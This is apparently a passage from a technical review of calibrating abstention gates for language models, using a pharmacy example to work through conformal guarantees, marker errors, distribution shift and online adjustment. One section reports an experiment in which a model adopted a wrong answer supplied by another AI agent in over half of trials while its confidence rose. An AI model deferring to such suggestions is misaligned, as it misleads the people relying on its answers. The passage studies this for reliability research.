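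One version of their method restores the symmetry by computing the first threshold from the calibration inputs and the new input together. Its guarantee is exact, but the software has to recompute the threshold for every new input. The second version computes both thresholds once and adds a margin for chance. Its guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming independent data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the researchers set the second version to accept 70% of pictures, with a target of 10% failures. Between 9.5% and 9.6% of the accepted sets lacked the correct class.

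This limit applies among accepted inputs, which is what the officer wants, but it covers sets of candidate answers. The CIFAR-10 sets held about 2.45 classes on average. For photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease, the sets held about 2.57 of the five grades on average. If the pharmacy released only the sets with a single candidate, it would be making a second selection that the guarantee does not cover.

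*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deals with single answers and starts from an earlier method that keeps a running total. With a target error rate of 3%, each released wrong answer adds 0.97, each released right answer subtracts 0.03, and a withheld answer leaves the total unchanged. The error rate among released answers is at most 3% when the total is zero or less, so it takes just over 32 right answers to offset one wrong one. The earlier method picks the most permissive threshold whose calibration total is −1 or lower. For the pharmacy, a threshold of 0.85 passes with a total of −7.2, and 0.80 fails with −0.05.

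Choosing the most permissive threshold that passes favours thresholds that did well by chance on the calibration examples, and the margin of 1 doesn't always make up for this. Wang and colleagues constructed a case with four score levels and 25 calibration examples, where an exact calculation gives an error of 20.8% for a target of 20%. The earlier method therefore doesn't guarantee its target, although the excess is small and its error stayed close to 20% or below it in their tests on real questions.

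Their replacement begins with an anchor, a strict threshold with a known safety margin. If the anchor releases a share *p* of questions with an error rate *r*, the margin is η = *p*(α − *r*). The gate may then become more permissive, but only by *h* further calibration answers, where

(1 − α)*h* ≤ (*n* + 1) η (1 − *u*)

and *u* is an upper limit on the chance that the anchor itself looks unsafe in the calibration sample. The left side is the most harm the extra answers could do if all of them were wrong, and the right side is what the anchor has in reserve.

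For the pharmacy, if the 0.90 threshold truly releases 60% of questions with an error of 1.5%, the margin in the formula is 0.009, *u* is about 0.18, and *h* can be at most 7. The gate could therefore add only seven answers to its 600. In practice, the officer would not know the margin and would need a separate set of labels to certify it.

In tests with a looser 20% error target, the method added more answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the anchor for a 32-billion-parameter model released 67.3% of answers. The extended gate released 77.5%, and 7.8% of those were wrong. The added answers were wrong 23% of the time, but the overall error rate stayed below the target because few of the anchor's answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, the extension increased the share of answers released by at most 1.8 percentage points for any of four models.

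The new method assumes independent draws, untied scores and a design fixed before calibration. Its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, while Learn then Test, which the previous section described, certifies the particular threshold that the officer will use. Learn then Test also released more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons. It is therefore the better choice for a single pharmacy with a single calibration set.

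### Averages and individual questions

All these guarantees average over questions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's response to a drug, and whose ranges are right 95% of the time. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older ones, so the average would give a 22-year-old patient little assurance.

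Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% for each patient if the guarantee has to hold whatever the data look like. If an input has zero probability of occurring exactly, as a precise combination of measurements might, a method that guarantees 1 − ε for each input must include each possible answer in its set with probability at least 1 − ε. With the pharmacy's four grades and ε = 10%, the sets would hold at least 3.6 grades on average, so a gate that releases an answer only when the set holds a single grade would rarely release one.

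This is because the calibration set contains no other examples of exactly that input. Without an assumption that similar inputs have similar answers, the data cannot rule out that the correct answer for this one is different.

Typed questions don't fit the theorem exactly, because each possible question has a tiny probability of recurring. Vovk points out that if an input recurs often enough, a method can calibrate on its repetitions alone. The pharmacy could do that for a question it receives every day, but for one it will see once in ten years, the practical obstacle is the same as in the theorem.

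Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use 99.5% sets for everybody, which are very wide. These sets fail for only 0.5% of all patients, so even if every failure falls in one such group, that group's failure rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better while covering every possible group of this size.

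They could do better by limiting the groups, for instance to patients who are similar to one another by some measure. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) surveys several such compromises, some of which add assumptions about the data.

The simplest compromise is to define the groups in advance. Vovk shows that if the procedure compares each new example only with calibration examples from its own category, the guarantee holds within every category. The officer could run it separately for common and rare drugs. Each group needs at least nine labelled questions for a 10% failure rate, or 33 for 3%, before a prediction set can exclude any answer, and many more for the sets to be useful.

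Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, applied the idea to abstention gates. Despite the title, their limits are the Clopper-Pearson kind from the previous section, computed group by group. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,172 school science questions, with a 10% target and δ = 5%. In one experiment, the calibration questions were split equally among easy, medium and hard, but half of the test questions were hard. A gate with one threshold for all questions exceeded the target in 47% of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded it in any trial.

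The overshoots were mostly small, since Qwen's average error with one threshold was 9.9%. Salem and colleagues also defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score instead, the figures for Qwen were 31% with one threshold and 2% with separate thresholds.

Their full method arranges the groups in a tree. It tries the threshold of the most specific group first, falls back to a broader group if that one fails, and divides δ among all the groups. These are the results on the science questions without any change in the mix:

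| Model | Answer rate, one threshold | Trials over target | Answer rate, tree of groups | Trials over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

The tree lowers the error but withholds many more answers. On a harder exam, it released almost no answers, which Salem and colleagues attribute to the models being too weak for a 10% target.

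With a single threshold, the error exceeded the 10% target in about 10% of trials, twice the permitted 5%. Two explanations are more likely than the small calibration set that Salem and colleagues blame. They measured the error on a test half of about 586 questions, where chance alone can push it above the target. They also picked each threshold from 100 candidates without correcting for the selection. The tree method lacks this correction too. It divides δ among groups but not among thresholds, so the usual proof does not establish its guarantee.

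### Conformal abstention for language models

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of candidates, so split conformal prediction doesn't apply directly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) instead calibrates the decision to answer. It scores agreement between sampled responses by how similar they are, then uses conformal risk control to set the threshold. The resulting guarantee limits the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

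Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that this is not what users need. Anyone can see how often a model answers, and the open question is how often its answers are right. They derive a lower limit on that rate from Bayes' rule:

(share of right answers released × base accuracy) / answer rate,

with small corrections for the number of calibration examples. The pharmacy's gate releases 810 of 900 right answers, the model's base accuracy is 90%, and the answer rate is 83.5%. With the corrections, the formula gives 96.9%.

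That is suspiciously close to the 97.0% that the officer observed. The Clopper-Pearson limit on the same data allowed a 3.9% error, guaranteeing only 96.1%. The formula gives a higher figure because its proof treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. Exchangeability makes the two equal on average over many calibration sets, but not in any particular one. The formula makes no allowance for the chance that the officer drew easy questions, which would make her limit too high. It gives a reasonable estimate of how often released answers are right, but not the finite-sample guarantee that the paper describes.

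Xu and colleagues also built a score from how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. On average across six datasets, 75.0% of the answers released with this score were right, a higher share than with any alternative they tried.

### When the marking is wrong

Every answer in a calibration set must be labeled correct or incorrect, and for free text a program usually does the labeling. The 2024 paper counts a response as correct if its similarity to the reference answer passes a cutoff. It also gives a conformal method for choosing the cutoff that limits how often a wrong response counts as a match. Even then, the true error rate can exceed the measured one by up to that limit.

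In general, the share of questions answered wrongly is at most the certified share plus the share where the gate releases a wrong answer that the marker has marked as correct. If the pharmacy certifies 3%, and the marker marks a wrong released answer as correct on another 2% of questions, the true share of wrong answers can be as high as 5%.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the software grouped the queries that returned the same result. It gave the largest group's result as the answer and used agreement between the queries as the confidence score. Conformal risk control set the threshold so that at most 10% of all questions would get a wrong answer.

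The usual marking program runs the model's query and a reference query on one sample database and compares the results. It can mark a wrong query as correct, because two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. Two SQL experts who marked the answers without seeing the program's results found that one model answered 20.0% of the questions wrongly and another 17.2%.

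The results of a stricter program, which compares the queries on several databases, also often differed from the experts' judgments. According to the experts, 15% to 18% of the answers it passed were wrong, and only about 36% of the answers it failed were wrong. Some of these disagreements came from the reference queries, which Liu and colleagues estimate are defective for 17.5% of the 508 questions.

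Errors in marking can make a gate stricter. Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of their calibration labels at random. Most released answers were right, so the flips created far more apparent errors than they hid. The answer rate for Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, and no trial went over the target. A lenient marker makes a gate less safe because it hides errors and creates few. The officer can check whether her own marker is too lenient or too strict by having a pharmacist re-mark a random sample of answers, including those that the program passed.

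She should also check whether the score and the verdicts come from the same source. Liu and colleagues computed each agreement score twice, once with queries grouped by the lenient program and once with queries grouped by the strict one. In all 16 comparisons, a score looked better when the program that had grouped the queries also marked the answers. For one model, the gain from the strict program's grouping was 8.3 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, when that program marked the answers, but 1.5 when experts did. A language model that judges whether sampled answers agree, and then marks those answers as right or wrong, could make a confidence score look better than it is in the same way.

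## How confidence behaves when inputs or context change

A certificate describes the questions the safety officer sampled. Suppose that six months later the pharmacy starts serving a cancer ward, and the staff ask about drugs that hardly appeared in the calibration set. The gate hasn't changed, but it is now in doubt whether low scores still pick out wrong answers in use (claim D).

### When an error rate carries over

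Prakash and colleagues state a condition under which a tested threshold keeps its error rate. With *s*(*x*) for the score and θ for the threshold, it is

P(wrong | *s*(*x*) ≥ θ) in use = P(wrong | *s*(*x*) ≥ θ) in calibration.

In words, the error among answers has to be the same in both places. That sounds circular, because it is exactly what the officer wants to know. But the proof shows that nothing in the gate itself can make the condition true:

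1. The officer fixes θ after calibration, and from then on the gate sees only the score.
2. Unless the score is perfect, some inputs reach the threshold and get wrong answers.
3. If no assumption links use to calibration, the inputs in use could all be of that kind.
4. The gate then releases every answer, and every answer is wrong.

The pharmacy's calibration set contains 25 such questions. If the staff asked only those, the gate would release a wrong answer every time, even though the certified model, software and threshold had not changed.

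The condition is stricter than safety requires, since a lower error in use would also be fine. The officer can't check it from the scores alone, because she would need to know which of the answers released in use are wrong. Threshold certificates and conformal guarantees don't solve this problem, because they assume that the data from calibration and use are independent draws from one population or are exchangeable.

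The proof describes a worst case, and nobody at the pharmacy chooses questions to defeat the gate. How much the error rises in practice depends on what has changed.

### Harder questions, same gate

On the calibration questions, the model got 10% wrong, and the gate released 25% of the wrong answers and withheld 10% of the right ones. Suppose the gate's two rates stay the same on 1,000 new questions, but the model gets 500 of them wrong. The gate then releases 125 wrong answers and 450 right ones, so the error rate among released answers rises from 3.0% in calibration to 125/575, or 21.7%.

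The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning wrong answers divided by right ones:

odds of error among answers = odds with no gate × miss rate / (1 − share of right answers withheld).

For this gate, the last factor is 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28, so the gate divides the odds of error by 3.6 on any mix of questions. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 32, and odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 3.6.

The score may still rank answers as well as it did before. If right answers get the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong ones, the AUROC is unchanged. But answers at or above the threshold, which used to be right 97% of the time, are now right 78% of the time.

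A score that stayed calibrated on the new questions would prevent this. At least a share θ of the answers scored θ or higher would then be right, however hard the questions were. But a calibrated score has to fall on harder questions, including the ones the model gets right, so the gate would withhold more right answers. The officer could correct for a badly calibrated score on familiar questions by moving the threshold, but she has no labels for unfamiliar questions, so she can't work out where to move it.

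At least this failure is visible. Calls to the pharmacist rise from 165 per thousand questions to 425, and somebody will ask why.

It is worse if the miss rate rises too. A model may answer questions about an unfamiliar drug by analogy with a familiar one, and be just as confident. Suppose the gate now releases 77% of the wrong answers:

| Per 1,000 questions | Calibration | Harder questions, same miss rate | Harder questions, higher miss rate |
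|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with no gate | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Miss rate | 25% | 25% | 77% |
| Wrong answers released | 25 | 125 | 385 |
| Right answers released | 810 | 450 | 450 |
| Calls to the pharmacist | 165 | 425 | 165 |
| Error among answers | 3.0% | 21.7% | 46.1% |

In the last column, the pharmacist gets exactly as many calls as before, but nearly half of the answers on the screen are wrong. Real changes can come close to this. When Balaji applied thresholds set on school mathematics to other subjects, the gates did barely better than releasing every answer.

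### Satellite images under cloud

Experiments are cleaner with image classifiers, because a researcher can degrade a picture in measured steps without changing its correct label. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) did this with satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*.

They took 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from everyday photographs, and one was a simple baseline that had learned nothing. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on top of it for each of four collections of labelled images. They then tested the classifiers on images with three kinds of damage, each in five grades:

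- cloud and shadow, with cloud covering from about a fifth of the image to all of it
- sensor noise, of the kind a failing detector produces
- motion blur, which smears each pixel over 3 to 21 neighbours

The classifiers were trained only on clean images. Their average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Noise reduced it more, to 15% and 8% at the same levels, and blur reduced it less, to 66% and 47%. Confidence fell much less than accuracy, so almost every model became overconfident. At the heaviest cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.32 for the best encoder to 0.82 for the worst.

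Lehmann and colleagues tested whether a gate would still help by withholding the least confident 10% of predictions and measuring how much the accuracy of the rest improved. As the damage increased, the gain shrank to zero. It fell slightly below zero for the baseline under cloud and for three satellite encoders under noise, meaning the withheld predictions were right more often than the released ones.

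Part of that decline follows from lower accuracy alone. If a share *a* of predictions is right and the gate withholds a tenth of all predictions, even a perfect ranking can raise accuracy by only *a*/9. That limit is 9.3 percentage points on the clean images but only 1.7 under the heaviest cloud. A gain near zero under the heaviest cloud is therefore weak evidence about the confidence score, although a negative gain still counts against it.

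Their other measure allows for this. Plot the error among answers against the answer rate, take the area under the curve, and subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give for the same accuracy. The remainder is the excess area, which is zero for a perfect score. For a score that ranks at random, it can be worked out in two steps:

- A random ranking has an error of 1 − *a* at every answer rate, so its area is 1 − *a*.
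- A perfect ranking makes no errors until the answer rate passes *a*, and its area comes to 1 − *a* + *a* ln *a*.

The difference is −*a* ln *a*. Putting the study's average accuracies into that formula gives a rough standard of comparison:

| Images | Accuracy | Measured excess area | Excess area of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | about 0.15 |
| Cloud, third grade | 34% | 0.187 | about 0.37 |
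| Cloud, fifth grade | 15% | 0.201 | about 0.28 |

On clean images, where the base error rate was 16%, ranking by confidence was about three-quarters of the way from random to perfect. At the third grade of cloud, the error rate was 66% and the ranking was about halfway to perfect. At the fifth grade, the error rate was 85% and the ranking was less than a third of the way. Both failures from the pharmacy example, a worse ranking and a higher base error rate, therefore happened together. Under blur, the excess area rose from 0.045 to 0.148.

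Lehmann and colleagues conclude that, in their experiments, a shift in the inputs "cannot be detected from the model's own confidence". Their test with withheld predictions doesn't quite establish this, because it compares images within one damaged set. It shows that confidence is poor at picking out the errors in that set, but confidence could still have dropped across the whole set by enough to raise an alarm.

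They also tested this more directly by measuring how far each damaged image's internal representation had moved from that of the clean version, and comparing that distance with the classifier's confidence. The correlation was about −0.07 for the satellite encoders and −0.17 for those trained on photographs. Confidence therefore hardly responded to the damage in any one image, though its average over thousands of images might still drop slightly.

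Averaged over the encoders in this analysis, 9.9% of test images had moved further than the median and got a wrong label with confidence above 0.9. The share was about 14% for the satellite encoders and 6% for the others. These errors would be the most harmful to a gate, because one set at 0.9 would release all of them.

As a possible explanation, Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders had learned to ignore disturbances. Their representations changed less when inputs were damaged, which would have given the classifier little evidence of the damage. But the representations of one encoder, Panopticon, also changed little, and it was the least overconfident of all. The two groups of encoders also differ in size and design.

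The ranking of encoders by calibration on clean images had almost no correlation (0.07) with their ranking at the third grade of cloud. If language models behave similarly, the officer could pick the best-calibrated score on her own questions and learn almost nothing about which score would stay well calibrated on the cancer ward.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. Lehmann and colleagues saw the same failure when they set the temperature using 400 clean images. At the third grade of cloud, the satellite encoders' average gap was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it.

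The damage in this study is synthetic. The heaviest grade covers the whole image with cloud, so nobody could expect an accurate label, but a useful confidence score would have fallen. Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the encoders, and they say that doing so might change the results.

### Language models on unfamiliar subjects

The evidence on language models is less bleak, partly because developers have begun to train models to report their confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence twice. The model gives the first number before it reasons, and training rewards that number for matching the share of right answers over several attempts at the question. The model gives the second number after it answers, and the reward depends on whether that particular answer was right.

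All the training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers. The tests added GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, along with the factual questions of TriviaQA and SimpleQA. These are the results for the second number, where the gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy:

| Test | 7B: right | 7B: gap | 7B: AUROC | 30B: right | 30B: gap | 30B: AUROC |
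|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Some of what the models learned clearly carried over to unfamiliar tests. Training on mathematics alone cut the smaller model's gaps on three such tests by more than half, from starting values of 0.419, 0.276 and 0.720. The larger model was about as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, and both models ranked their TriviaQA answers at least as well as their mathematics answers.

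The smaller model's gap on SimpleQA was still ten times its gap on mathematics. On GPQA its gap was moderate, but its confidence was not much better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so a gate could have done little to separate them. The mathematics figures also look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

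SimpleQA's questions are so hard that the model gets 95% of them wrong, which makes the odds of error 19 to 1. A gate that divided those odds by 3.6, like the pharmacy's, would still leave 84% of its released answers wrong.

A further experiment supports the worry about using familiar questions to choose a score. Finlay and colleagues trained a second version of each model with the two rewards swapped. For the smaller model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated than the original on mathematics, with a gap of 0.024 against 0.028, but worse on SimpleQA, with a gap of 0.529 against 0.296. A developer who tested both versions only on mathematics would probably have picked the one that was worse on SimpleQA.

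Probes can fail badly on a new subject. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to three models on mathematics and tested them on programming tasks and factual questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.84 on mathematics to 0.62 on code, and its gap rose from 0.12 to 0.71.

The 71-point gap on programming tasks is large but not dangerous, because the probe's scores must have been far too low. The model was right on 77% of those tasks, so the scores couldn't have been 71 points too high on average. A gate using them would have withheld most of the answers. On factual questions, the smallest model was right only 20% of the time and its probe had a gap of 46 points, so its scores must have been mostly too high. The same kind of probe can therefore make a gate useless on one subject and unsafe on another, and its results on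 mathematics wouldn't show which to expect.

Li and colleagues' own method trains the model to state its confidence before it answers, with separate rewards for the confidence and the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the stated confidence had a gap of 0.10 on mathematics, 0.16 on code and 0.26 on factual questions, while its AUROC stayed close to 0.7 on all three. It ranked mathematics answers worse than the probe (0.71 against 0.84) but held up better on code and factual questions.

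The separate rewards seem to matter. When Li and colleagues applied a single combined reward to the whole response, the AUROC on code dropped from 0.74 to 0.52. Finlay and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method, without separate rewards, on their own 7-billion-parameter model, and its gap grew from 0.070 on mathematics to 0.387 on GPQA.

A third approach learns from whether a model's answers agree, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, had a model answer each calibration question twice and recorded only whether the two answers matched. They trained a small classifier to predict a match from the model's internal activity, then rescaled its output using more pairs of answers. In use, the model answers once and the classifier supplies the confidence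 score.

The tests covered three kinds of change. The first was a change of language, with calibration on mathematics problems in some languages and testing on others, for example the Romance languages against the rest. The average gap was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for ordinary token probabilities and 0.175 for stated confidence. The second was a move between two sets of mathematics problems, where the gap was 0.095, close to the 0.101 for token probabilities. The third was a move among three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, where the gap was 0.157 against 0.290.

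Zollo and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method, which did less well. It only rescaled the token probabilities to match the rate of agreement. On mathematics, this worked about as well as the trained classifier when calibration and test questions came from the same set, with a gap of 0.045. The gap rose to 0.140 when they came from different sets, which was worse than leaving the token probabilities unchanged.

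Comparing these figures with the results on familiar questions shows that the loss comes from what a score learns from its calibration questions, which can go wrong on other questions. The trained classifier's gap roughly doubled on mathematics, from 0.046 to 0.095. Token probabilities need no fitting, and their gap did not change when the calibration data came from another set. The same is true of agreement among 100 fresh samples, the score that takes the most compute in the study. But a score that learns nothing from calibration questions can still be badly calibrated everywhere, as token probabilities were on the knowledge questions.

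Zollo and colleagues state that their method's formal guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change. Even when the inputs don't change, the guarantee covers how well the score predicts agreement, not correctness. All three studies report calibration and ranking, but none sets a threshold on one subject and counts the wrong answers released on another. Their results therefore suggest that some scores are more promising than others, but they don't give the error rate the officer has to certify.

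### The same question in a different context

A language model's confidence score can also change even when the question stays the same, because it depends on everything in the prompt. The same question can come with a colleague's opinion, an earlier conversation or an extract from a document. If the officer calibrated on questions without this context, the model may score the same questions quite differently in use.

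Removing information may not lower a model's confidence much. When Prakash and colleagues blanked out the images in their visual questions, confidence stayed almost as high in many combinations of model and test. High confidence is appropriate if the model switches its answer to "unanswerable". But their measure doesn't require the answer to stay the same, so a high value can't be used to tell whether a model noticed the missing image or guessed.

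Adding misleading information can raise confidence. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 53 factual questions, four times under each of nine conditions. In some conditions, the prompt included an answer that supposedly came from another AI agent. The wrong suggestions were near misses, such as the date a paper was published when the question asked about the date of an event. These are the results when the model could search the web but couldn't open pages or run code:

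| What the model saw | Right | Gave the suggested wrong answer | Mean confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 32.5% | 0% | 45.5 |
| Wrong suggestion first | 34.0% | 54.2% | 69.2 |
| Wrong suggestion first, labelled as unverified | 33.5% | 49.5% | 63.6 |
| Wrong suggestion after the model had answered | 37.8% | 31.6% | 63.4 |
| Right suggestion first | 99.5% | – | 77.2 |

A wrong suggestion raised the model's mean confidence by almost 24 points and left its accuracy about the same. More than half of the model's answers now matched the suggestion, so it must mostly have replaced responses that were already wrong or unsure. This is a serious change for a gate, because the errors it would have caught are the ones whose confidence scores likely rose.

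The model was only 8 points more confident after correct suggestions than after wrong ones. Labelling the suggestion as unverified made little difference.

When the model could also open pages and run code, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy only from 97.6% to 95.3% and mean confidence from 91.3 to 90.9. The pharmacy's model may therefore be less vulnerable to wrong suggestions if it consults a drug reference.

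This is a single experiment on one model, and its results are exploratory. Liu preregistered the design with a rule that fewer than 5% of trials in each condition could exceed the permitted number of tool calls. Overall, 15.5% of trials exceeded it, which made the round inconclusive under the preregistration. Liu also planned tests for accuracy and the adoption of wrong answers, but not for the observed rise in confidence. Liu reports only mean confidence, so readers can't tell how many wrong answers would have crossed a given threshold.

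Conformal guarantees can also fail when the context changes. Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that set coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw unanimous wrong answers from their peers, even though the questions were unchanged.

A pharmacist who types "I think these two are fine together, but can you check?" makes this kind of suggestion. The calibration set represents such questions only if the officer collects them as the staff typed them, along with anything else the software adds to the prompt.

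## Guarantees for unfamiliar inputs and what they require

Once the cancer ward starts sending questions, the officer's certificate no longer covers what the gate receives. Prakash and colleagues' argument implies that nothing inside the gate can fix this, so any new guarantee needs something that links the new questions to the old ones. This can be a sample of the new questions without answers, feedback on the answers the gate releases, labelled examples of other kinds of question, or a known limit on how complicated the correct answers can be.

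### Reweighting the calibration set

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 calibration questions were about cancer drugs, and such questions will make up half of the total once the ward joins. The officer has no marked answers from the ward, but she can make her old cancer questions count for more. The weight of a question *x* is

*w*(*x*) = frequency of *x* in use / frequency of *x* in calibration.

That gives a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a cancer question and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for any other. Suppose 35 of the gate's 835 released answers were about cancer drugs, including 15 of its 25 errors. With the weights, the 835 answers count as about 619 and the 25 errors as about 81, so she should expect 13% of released answers to be wrong instead of 3%.

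*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) builds these weights into conformal prediction. Split conformal prediction counts every calibration question equally when it sets its cutoff. In the weighted version, calibration question *i* gets the share *w*(*xᵢ*) / [Σ*w*(*xⱼ*) + *w*(*x*)], where *x* is the new question. The new question gets the remaining share, and the method treats its score as the worst possible. The prediction set then contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over the new mix of questions.

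The proof assumes that the officer knows *w*, and that a given question has the same correct answers in both places. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of questions changes but the correct answers don't. The second assumption is plausible for drug interactions, which don't depend on who asks. It can fail when a question leaves out context. For example, a question about the usual dose of methotrexate may not name the disease, and the dose is much lower for arthritis than for many cancers.

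The old and new questions must also overlap. If only 10 of the 1,000 calibration questions had been about cancer drugs, each would have a weight of 50, and a new cancer question would carry 50/1,050, or 4.8%, of the total weight. Because that exceeds an ε of 3%, the answer set would have to include every possible answer, and a gate that releases only one-candidate sets would call the pharmacist. If the calibration set came from a pharmacy that never received such questions, *w* would be infinite and the guarantee would not apply.

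Even with good overlap, unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative. A common estimate is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which gives 360 out of 1,000 for the pharmacy with 100 cancer questions.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They aimed for 90% coverage and skewed the test sample towards certain conditions. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the skewed sample, and the weighted version covered 90.8% when it used the true weights. Coverage was 91.0% when they estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of being new, *p*/(1 − *p*) is proportional to *w*. The test was favourable because they skewed the sample with a formula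 that one of their two classifiers fits exactly.

Typed questions are much harder to weight than five measurements, and the method's coverage depends on knowing this ratio or approximating it well (*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, 2022). In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) turn each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They train a classifier on these numbers to tell a batch of new questions from the calibration questions, and compute the weights from its output. To stop one very unfamiliar question from forcing a prediction set that includes everything, they replace that question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set.

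This change lowers the guaranteed coverage to 1 − ε minus a gap, which depends on how much the score distributions differ between old and new questions. If questions with similar meanings have similar score distributions, the gap is small. The officer can't calculate the gap, because she would need the correct answers to the new questions. Two questions that differ only in the name of a drug may have nearly the same meaning on this scale, even if the model is usually right about one drug and often wrong about the other.

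Lin and colleagues tested 16 open language models, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models fell below the 90% coverage target on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised every model's median coverage and made large shortfalls rarer, but its prediction sets were somewhat larger. Both weighted methods guarantee set coverage but do not bound the error rate among released answers.

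### Adjusting the gate after mistakes

Instead of estimating how the questions have changed, a gate can respond to its own mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the failure rate setting of conformal prediction after every question. Let ε be the target, εₜ the setting for question *t*, and errₜ equal to 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not. The rule is

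εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ),

where γ controls the size of each step. With ε = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the setting by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over *T* questions. All the settings in between cancel, which leaves

number of misses − ε*T* = (first setting − last setting) / γ.

The setting can't fall below −γ, because once it drops below zero the set includes every possible answer, so the set can't miss and the setting rises again. If the setting starts at 0.10, the right-hand side is at most 0.11/0.01 = 11. There can then be at most 111 misses in the first 1,000 questions and 1,011 in the first 10,000, even if someone picks the questions to cause misses.

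The same arithmetic allows long runs of misses. After 900 hits in a row, the setting would have risen from 0.10 to 1, and it would then take 112 misses in a row to bring it below zero. That is 112 misses in 1,012 questions, which is within the limit. A long run of easy questions therefore makes the rule most permissive just before the hard ones arrive. A larger γ shortens the worst run of misses but makes the sets fluctuate more. The average is also a weak requirement, since a rule could meet a 10% target by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answers the tenth time.

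Later work has made the method react faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the sets are built from past data but keeps the update rule, so the long-run guarantee still holds. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a bound for short stretches. The original method's bound for these required that the size of the shift was known, the data followed a particular statistical model and nobody retrained the predictor. The newer bound requires none of this, although turning it into a statement about coverage still requires coverage to vary smoothly with the setting. *CAS* (2026) applies the original rule to a search agent whose behaviour keeps changing and describes the result as exact coverage over time, which is true only in the limit of infinitely many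 questions.

The rule requires feedback after every question on whether the set contained the correct answer, but nobody checks the answers that an abstention gate withholds.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each released answer. It keeps a list of 1,000 possible thresholds, each with a weight, and repeats these steps:

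1. Pick a threshold at random, favouring those with higher weights.
2. Release the answer if its score reaches the threshold, and withhold it otherwise.
3. Work out what the outcome would have cost at other thresholds.
4. Lower the weight of each threshold according to its estimated cost.

In the third step, a single mark gives information about many thresholds. If the gate releases an answer scored 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have released it too, so the mark applies to all of them. If the gate withholds the answer, every threshold above 0.8 would also have withheld it.

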